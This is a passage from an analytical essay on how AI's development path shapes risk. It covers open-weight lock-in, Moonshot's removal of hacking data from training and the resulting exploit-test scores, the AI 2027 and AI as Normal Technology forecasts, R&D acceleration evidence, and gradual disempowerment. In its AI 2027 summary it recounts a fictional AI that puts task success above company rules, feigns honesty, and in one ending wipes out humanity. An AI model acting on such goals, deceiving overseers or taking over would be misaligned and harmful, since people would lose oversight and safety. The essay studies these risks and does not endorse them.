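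But the open alternative survived. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3, and Meta and the French company Mistral later released the weights of their own models. Switching models can also be easier than Fletcher and Khan suggest. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, needed only one short command to try Moonshot's model, because Moonshot accepts requests in OpenAI's format. That format has become a standard, as QWERTY did, but it makes the models behind it easier to swap. A hospital that has spent a year testing and approving one model would find switching much harder.

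Closed models might still gain a self-reinforcing lead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed-model developers could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. A better model would then attract more users, who would provide more feedback.

Some decisions are also much harder to reverse than others. A company can publish the weights of a private model whenever it likes, but nobody can recall an open model that people have downloaded, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, says the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This irreversibility is lock-in in the strictest sense, and it doesn't depend on feedback between buyers and sellers.

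### Why the route could matter for risk

How developers build and release a system may affect its goals, how easily people can understand it, and what they can use it for.

In the late 2022 post that introduced the Strange equation, Krishnan suggested that an AI's morality would come from its training. In a loose sense this is hard to deny, since a neural network starts as random numbers and must get its tendencies from somewhere. The important question for safety is whether developers can choose that morality. Anthropic published one method for doing so in December 2022. It wrote a list of principles and trained a model to judge and revise its own answers against them. Fletcher and Khan value this approach partly because people can read the principles and argue with them, though that doesn't guarantee that the model has learned them.

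Microsoft AI (2026) gives another reason to think that the route matters. The company prefers its models to learn abilities themselves rather than through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Distillation is faster, but Microsoft AI thinks the resulting intelligence is harder to steer. If so, two models could get the same score on a coding test but respond quite differently to correction. However, this is a design principle from a company explaining its own choices, and measuring the difference would require comparing two equally capable models.

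Even the choice of chips could affect the risk. The DeepMind paper notes that transformers gain the ability to train on many calculations at once by giving up some ability to reason through long sequences of steps. It gives this as one reason for leaving "goal drift" to later research. Goal drift is the possibility that a model might think its way to new ideas while in use, and that its goals would change as a result. A network designed for different chips might lack this limitation, and the danger could then arrive sooner. (The paper dates from 2025, and models have since become much better at long tasks, so the limitation may already be less of a comfort.)

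The route also affects which safeguards are available. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close a customer's account, but it can't do either when someone runs a downloaded copy on their own machine. The DeepMind paper assumes that dangerous abilities will first appear in models that a few large developers control. It warns that guarding any one component would achieve very little if such abilities came from combining many components that are each easy to reproduce.

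### How quickly competitors catch up

The first argument for convergence is that no one stays ahead for long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between each major open-weight model's release and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
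| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The difference suggests that public tests make the followers look closer than they are, perhaps because some developers prepare for the questions. Raschka notes that companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released. But even ten months is short compared with the years that QWERTY's rivals had.

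There are good reasons for abilities to converge. A bank, a hospital and a games company want different things from an AI, but all benefit if it can write software, follow instructions and plan ahead. Developers who sell to the same customers and compete on the same tests therefore tend to improve the same skills. One study in the DeepMind paper found that, across eight standard tests, three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models from many developers. The first factor, which resembles general competence, rose smoothly with computing power regardless of who built the model.

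Convergence may also result partly from copying. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. When labs develop similar models independently, the similarity is some evidence that most development paths lead to the same result, but when one lab copies another, it is only evidence that copying is easy.

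The leading developers use similar networks, chips and data even when they don't copy one another, which considerably weakens the argument from quick imitation. Because these companies have taken nearly the same path, their results are good evidence that no single company's choices determine what AI will be able to do, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if the whole field had taken a different one.

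### Removing the hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provided a small test of whether deliberately changing the course of development makes a difference. During K3.1 Pro's later training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, though training on security tasks comes fairly close.

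Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested versions trained with and without the material on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

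| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

K3.1 Pro gained 57.2 percentage points over K3 when its training included the security material. Removing that material reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The other five-sixths came from the rest of the training, which makes sense because finding a flaw to fix it is much the same work as finding one to exploit it.

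The removal doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%. It might have had a larger effect if Moonshot had started from scratch. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, so the new model probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.

Moonshot's restraint also has a limited effect while other developers make different choices. Anyone who finds the released model too weak can download V4.1-Flash, which scored higher. But Moonshot wanted only to avoid advancing what the best available models could do, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

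The example is strong evidence for a narrow kind of convergence, in which developers who want to sell a model that is good at programming will get one that is also fairly good at hacking, unless they give up much more than a few training datasets. It is weaker evidence about goals, because Moonshot measured what the model could do when told to attack a program, not how readily it would do so unasked.

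### If a new paradigm took over

The Google DeepMind paper relies on an explicit assumption that AI development will continue along its present route. It defines the current paradigm broadly, as systems that use growing amounts of computing power and data for learning and search, with better algorithms to make them more efficient. A replacement for the transformer could easily fit this definition. The paper gives systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human brains as examples that wouldn't fit.

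Part of the argument for this assumption is path dependence under another name. The paper points to the current paradigm's head start in money and expertise, the weak incentive to fund rivals, and the existing investments that would lose value in a switch. The prediction that this paradigm will continue is more useful than a date for AGI in at least one respect, because it lets safety researchers test their methods on today's systems and expect them to apply to the next few generations.

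A second assumption, approximate continuity, is that AI's general abilities won't jump suddenly when developers add computing power, data and research effort gradually. Abilities could still improve very quickly over time. Suppose a model's test score rises by ten points whenever its developer multiplies these inputs by ten. If AI takes over most of the research, the developer might achieve that tenfold increase in two months instead of two years. The score would then rise much faster, but each tenfold increase in inputs would still add ten points.

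The paper's argument allows for some surprises, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general. By this standard, a model that suddenly became excellent at chemistry but couldn't plan an experiment would be less worrying than one that suddenly improved at everything. The evidence for continuity is decent but leaves room for error. In one study the paper cites, researchers' predictions of overall scores across a tenfold increase in computing power were off by up to 20 percentage points, so a model expected to score 60% could score 80%.

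If progress within the current paradigm stalled, much of the paper's research would lose its relevance, but so would many of the dangers it addresses. If something better replaced the paradigm, the paper says many of its plans would no longer be appropriate and DeepMind would have to fundamentally reconsider its approach. The evidence for continuity would also be much weaker, because it comes mostly from systems built in the current way.

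Some precautions would probably still work under a new paradigm. A bank can refuse to give an AI access to its accounts whatever kind of program it is, and a developer can limit who is able to copy it. But methods for inspecting the inside of a neural network might be worthless for a system that wasn't one. Safety research is therefore one of the investments that a new paradigm could make useless, and unlike a data centre, it might take years to replace when time was short.

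### What could easily have gone differently

Google had a working conversational AI, LaMDA, in 2021, but held it back because of concerns about safety and its reputation. About eighteen months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which used the same type of network and had 100 million users within two months. Fletcher and Khan think that if Google had released LaMDA in mid-2021, today's industry would be unrecognisable, and that Anthropic would probably not exist. (By their own account, Anthropic's founders had set it up in February 2021, so it would have had to fail rather than never begin.)

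If these accounts are broadly right, which company led and when the public first met a good chatbot were contingent. The sale of such chatbots seems much less contingent, because two companies had the technology within a short time of each other and demand was enormous. The same goes for programming ability and the hacking ability that accompanies it. By contrast, developers can still choose whether to make a model's weights public, although publication is irreversible.

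Transformers are harder to classify. They had real competitors and their lead has reinforced itself, but they may also have won because they worked better once there was enough data, and developers are already replacing some of their parts. Learning from large amounts of data seems more likely than the transformer to have won under almost any set of earlier choices.

The goals of AI systems are the most important feature and the one with the least evidence. Moonshot's comparison suggests a way to get more. A developer could train two models to the same level of ability, one with distillation and one without, and measure how often each deceives its users, exceeds its instructions or resists correction. If the models behaved alike in many such comparisons, people who define AGI only by its abilities would have less to worry about.

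## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology as forecasts that follow the path

In April 2025 two groups of forecasters described how AI would develop and spread, as critics of endpoint definitions recommend. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes events almost month by month, with superintelligence arriving in December 2027. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expects gradual change like that which followed electricity and the internet. The two groups still disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, which suggests that studying the path is not enough to settle the question.

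### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. In early 2026 its AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50%, so researchers improve their methods as much in one week as they used to in a week and a half. The scenario then passes through four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
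|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Do the best programmer's work in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research vastly better than the best person | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task much better than the best person | December 2027 |

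At the first milestone, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its AI, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing time and the AI isn't yet good at choosing which ones to run. By September, progress is 50 times as fast, or about a year's worth every week.

By then the AI cares more about succeeding at its tasks than about following the company's rules. The company tried to train it to be honest, but the training couldn't distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest, except in a few areas with checkable answers.

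The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, people stop in time to build a safer system. The forecasters wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Both endings reach superintelligence, though by different routes, so the story assumes that AI's capabilities will converge but that what happens to people depends strongly on the path.

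### Where the dates come from, and how they moved

Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Its date for automated coding relies on time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Horizons had doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024, and every four months since. If growth kept getting faster, AI could reach 80% reliability by March 2027 on software tasks that take people years. The forecasters also allowed for differences between METR's tasks and real work.

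The forecasters had no trend to extend beyond automated coding, so for each later milestone they estimated how long people would need to reach it without AI's help, then divided that time by how much they expected AI to speed up the work. A step that would take people five years takes six months if AI makes research ten times as fast, but 20 months if it makes research three times as fast. The later dates are therefore very sensitive to the estimated speed-up. The forecasters thought events in 2027 could plausibly unfold about five times faster or slower than in their story.

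The AI 2027 forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their medians were later, and they never said it would probably arrive by the end of that year. (A train's most common delay may be two minutes even if more than half of all trains are later than that.) Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two groups from November 2025, gives the medians of three of the forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when AI 2027 was published and 2030 seven months later. Over the same period, Eli Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035 and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033.

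In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, checked its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July it raised that figure to about 75%. The story predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The group also found a mistake in one of its published graphs. Time horizons for 80% reliability were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published one.

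The dates then moved closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

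These forecasts concern different milestones, so they don't form a single series. Even so, forecasters moved their expected dates two to four years later, then reversed most of that change. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but studying the path hasn't made those estimates stable.

### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate several processes that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use these methods. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows.

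Training a model, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it each happen at a different speed. A laboratory might take a few weeks to train a model that reads X-rays better than any radiologist. Turning it into a product that works with hospital records and satisfies regulators could take a few years, and hospitals might then need another decade to reorganise their staff around it. Electricity spread like this. Factory owners first used electric motors to replace the steam engine and left everything else where it was. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

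In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor list some limits on speed: companies have to build products, change how people work and comply with regulations. Narayanan's lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, add that testing a model doesn't show whether a product based on it is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will still do many jobs better than the best AI for at least the next 50 years.

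*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that *AI as Normal Technology* moves too quickly from "AI's effects arrive gradually" to "AI is like earlier technologies", since the effects might be gradual only at first. This objection is reasonable. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory it powered, an AI that writes software can help build the products that businesses are waiting for. Some products would still need regulatory approval, so the delays would probably shrink more in some industries than in others.

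Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means spreading many separate defences across society. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience can still limit the damage when one defence fails. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

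"AI as Normal Technology" also points out that its case for resilience is separate from its argument about jobs, which rests on slow diffusion. Many readers accept the argument about jobs but reject the paper's views on safety. These positions are consistent, because a criminal who wants to use AI to attack a power grid doesn't have to wait for the electricity company to adopt it.

### What the two groups agreed on

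The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people. Among other things, they agreed that:

- AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, but would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade.
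- AI might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
- Nobody had solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, so AI should not control critical systems.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic.

Two of their shared predictions have not held up well. Both camps thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If mathematics counts as science, that prediction failed more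 than two years early. Both camps underestimated the pace of AI progress, so their agreement was less reassuring than it looked.

The two forecasts differ mainly on what happens when AI does AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once the research is fully automated. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold it back. They think developers can't build strong AGI just by making models bigger, because it would have to learn from use in the world, which limits how fast it can develop. They accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.

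Part of this dispute is about the definition of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor treat strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, as they did when they argued that AGI is not a milestone. AI 2027 treats it as something a company could build internally. Both forecasts describe a path, but they differ on what would count as reaching its end.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

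METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is a little over six doublings away, so at this pace AI would complete year-long tasks half the time by autumn 2028. *AI 2027* predicted 80% reliability on even longer tasks by March 2027, so for its forecast to hold, the trend must become much steeper very soon.

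The doubling time looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, and a systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could really be 12 or 62, but a factor of 2.3 is only slightly more than one doubling, so the error would move the 2028 date by about four months.

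How well the tests represent real work matters more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. However, The Rundown AI notes that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated. Results also vary greatly by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

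A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a time horizon of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% reliability, where horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI. If that ratio stayed constant, horizons for real work would lag behind those for the tests by five doublings, or about 18 months. But Naam finds the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer.

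The best evidence for *AI 2027* comes from Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators used internal data to estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which they calculate is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecasting model.

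The estimate is quite uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that different assumptions about the difficulty of test questions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only 8%. The investigators didn't run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the investigators saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Outsiders therefore can't properly check the evidence on the question that divides the two groups, even though both had asked for such information to be made public.

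A faster pace also doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion has begun. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI is a useful research tool, as computers were before it. An explosion would require each improvement in AI to increase the speed-up, and bottlenecks could prevent this.

Research judgement could be one such bottleneck. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is in tension with Lifland and colleagues' model, which, when fitted to the 1.7 figure, usually implies that AI's research judgement already matched a median researcher's in September. However, designing tests is only one part of research, and people at OpenAI told interviewers that its coding agent had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas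 they had credited people with the ideas behind the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

Checking could be another bottleneck. The day after OpenAI released its mathematical results, it withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A computer can check a formal proof, but nobody has an equivalent program for deciding whether a research project is worth a month of computing time.

Taken together, the evidence from 2026 strongly indicates that AI is speeding up AI research, but it is much less informative about whether the speed-up will keep growing.

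### Whether slow adoption limits the effects

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America. That rate fits both forecasts, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to hand over work to AI slowly, and *AI 2027* didn't predict mass unemployment by then either. Its entry for late 2026 has AI taking some jobs and creating others, with most of the trouble falling on junior programmers.

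AI companies have been much quicker to adopt AI. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development work that Claude led under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. This measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

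The argument from slow diffusion is weaker against the path in *AI 2027*, which needs only one early adopter. An AI company can start using its own model on the day it finishes training it. Banks and hospitals could take another twenty years to adopt AI without delaying the company's AI research.

Slow adoption could indirectly delay AI research. AI companies need chips, electricity and money, and much of the money has to come from customers. In *AI 2027*, a shortage of computing power for experiments holds back even 300,000 superhuman researchers. If slow adoption kept revenue down, the companies would have fewer chips and the research would slow. Slow adoption isn't necessarily safe, since people could still gradually lose their influence as they hand over one decision after another.

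### Patel and Erdil on the same evidence

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

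Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Patel and Erdil give dates ten years apart, but for different things. AI could match every expert by 2030 and still need another decade to take over all the work, especially if much of it requires robots and new factories. Patel and Erdil probably do disagree about how far success in mathematics will carry over to other fields, since proofs are unusually easy to check. Erdil also gives a 20% chance of such an upheaval within about two years, which would justify a lot of preparation even for someone whose median is 2040.

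### Vivid stories and broken trends

When a forecast describes a path, people can start checking it long before the path ends. The *AI 2027* team could grade its own predictions after ten months. One member had published a similar story in 2021, correctly predicting training runs that cost $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports.

But each added detail makes a story less likely to be true, even though it often makes the story seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a break in relations combined with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events can't be more likely together than either one alone. The invasion supplied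 a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

If *AI 2027* contained ten important details, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, the whole story would have about a 35% chance of being true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges this trade-off between detail and probability, but thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely. That is fair as long as readers know which details the argument needs. The automated research could still lead to superintelligence if Chinese spies never stole OpenBrain's model, but probably not if AI never learned to choose good experiments.

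Trends can also break. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original forecast, though measured on a harder set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons* had suggested that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

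Even if a trend continues, forecasters need an endpoint to get a date from it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that a higher test score usually shows that one model is better than another, but not how much better. A small rise in a score could mean a huge gain in real ability or almost none.

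In 2025 the two groups said they were working on measurements that would distinguish between their predicted futures before either arrived. The speed-up at Anthropic is an obvious candidate. If it is still about 1.9 at the end of 2027, AI will look like a very good research tool, but if it has reached 10, Narayanan and Kapoor will find it hard to defend their view that AI is a normal technology.

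## Gradual disempowerment and lock-in as risks that build up along the way

If AI spreads slowly, people will have more time to notice and fix problems, but some problems get harder to fix the longer they last. Several writers describe existential catastrophes that would take decades, with no particular day on which AGI arrived. The philosopher William MacAskill adds that AI could make institutions and values far more durable than any in history, so choices made along the way might last as long as civilisation does.

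### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence seizes the world's resources to pursue its own goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society and make one another worse, until a shock that a healthier society could have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

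Kasirzadeh's example is a "perfect storm" in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake recordings are so common that people can't agree on what is true, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into networks through smart fridges and mirrors. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Unstable financial markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust their governments, and countries with crises at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

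This story doesn't need AGI, because many separate systems do the damage. People already worry about manipulation, surveillance and unemployment, but usually treat them as social problems and leave extinction to other researchers. Kasirzadeh thinks this division is a mistake if the social problems can build up into an existential one. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh similarly criticizes a model of how humanity might survive AI for leaving out accumulative mechanisms.

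Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can quickly reach almost everyone, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of the economies and supply chains it disrupted recovered. The perfect storm is a much better explanation of how a collapse might happen than of why the survivors could never rebuild.

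Risk can also build up on a much smaller scale. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) considers an unhappy person who talks to a chatbot every day. Each reply might be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but it also influences what the person says next, which in turn influences the chatbot's next reply. A safety test that grades replies one at a time would miss any harm that comes from the sequence. The paper offers this as a plausible mechanism but doesn't show how often it happens.

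### When institutions stop needing people

In gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence without any collapse. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the idea that large institutions serve people partly because they need them. AI could remove that need in three areas:

- **The economy.** Companies pay people because they need their work, and make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI does the work and makes the business decisions, people lose their wages and then much of their influence as customers.
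- **Culture.** People have always written the songs, sermons and news reports that shape other people's beliefs. If AI produces most of these, ideas could spread because they exploit human weaknesses, even if they make people's lives worse.
- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, and uses AI to run its offices and police its streets, has less reason to listen to its citizens.

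Each change makes the others more likely. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has a reason to help them grow. Their growth puts more people out of work and makes the government depend on them even more. If AI also shapes what people read and believe, people may find it harder to agree on what to object to. Businesses and governments that refuse to delegate to AI could lose to rivals that delegate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but their work reflects human values less well, important work will increasingly drift away from those values.

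Oil gives a rough idea of how this might work. Some governments with large oil revenues have been able to keep taxes low and ignore public opinion. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. If AI revenue has similar effects, the order of events could matter a great deal, and countries would do well to strengthen their institutions before the money arrives.

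Kulveit and colleagues don't think making each AI system do what its designers want would be enough to prevent disempowerment. An obedient AI can still replace a worker, and an obedient AI police force can still make a government less dependent on public support. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment, and that it could end in extinction because people need substantial resources to live well.

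Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can eventually replace people in most important roles. That AI would probably meet many definitions of AGI at some stage, though exactly when wouldn't matter much. If a bank replaces one manager a month with AI for ten years, its staff lose control gradually, not in any particular month, and an announcement in year six that AGI had arrived would change very little.

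People can lose influence without losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses separate quantities for how much influence people have at a given time and how likely they are to keep or regain it. Most British adults couldn't vote in 1830, but nearly all could a century later, partly because factories and armies needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of leverage, which is their best reason for thinking that the loss of influence could be permanent.

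*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests another reason. Institutions that see human judgement as slow and expensive delegate more decisions to AI, and people who no longer make those decisions gradually lose the skill to challenge them. But people can often relearn a skill if they have books, time and a reason to practise. The last step in the paper's argument, from lost skills to permanent disempowerment, is therefore less certain than the earlier ones.

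### How small yearly risks add up

Slow risks can matter because small yearly chances add up. Suppose the chance that people irreversibly lose control of their institutions is 0.5% each year, a figure invented for illustration. If the years are independent, the chance of avoiding this for 50 years is 0.995^50, or about 78%, which leaves about a 22% chance that it happens.

The total changes a lot if earlier events affect the yearly risk:

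| Yearly risk | Chance of loss within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| Rises by 0.5 percentage points each decade, to 2.5% | 5% | 26% | 53% |
| Falls by 0.1 percentage points each decade, to 0.1% | 5% | 11% | 14% |

In the second row, smaller losses in each decade leave people less able to prevent the irreversible one. In the third, people learn from their mistakes. All three rows are identical for the first ten years, so a decade without disaster would not show which is right. Finding out would require looking at what drives the risk, such as whether officials could still do their jobs without AI.

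The risks in different years are unlikely to be independent. If a government dismisses its tax inspectors this year, it starts next year without them. The risks may also share an unknown cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is 5% every year and a 90% chance that there is no risk at all. The risk in the first year is still 0.5%, but the total over 50 years is only about 9%, because all the dangerous years fall within the same 10% case. Each safe year would also be some evidence that there was never any risk.

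Assuming that each year's risk is independent makes more sense for asteroid strikes than for Kasirzadeh's perfect storm. One asteroid missing Earth doesn't make the next more likely to hit, but weaker institutions make a society more vulnerable to the next shock.

### Jedlička's case for resistance

The second row of the table assumes that losses lead to more losses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for considering only this kind of feedback. Jedlička argues that they treat society as a passive audience for technology, when people often fight changes that threaten them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the textile workers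 were.

Institutions also differ between countries. The European Union's social security systems might absorb job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere, and the Chinese Communist Party has tight control over how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore expects AI's effects to diverge, with disempowerment in some places and restrictions or open conflict in others. Within a country, people who work for AI companies or grow attached to AI companions could defend the technology against those who have lost their jobs to it.

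Expectations about an endpoint can also change the path, even if nobody ever reaches that endpoint. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction of AGI could instead prevent AGI, if it frightened people into stopping the research. Jedlička calls such a break in society's behaviour a "social singularity", which could happen years before any breakthrough in AI, or prevent one.

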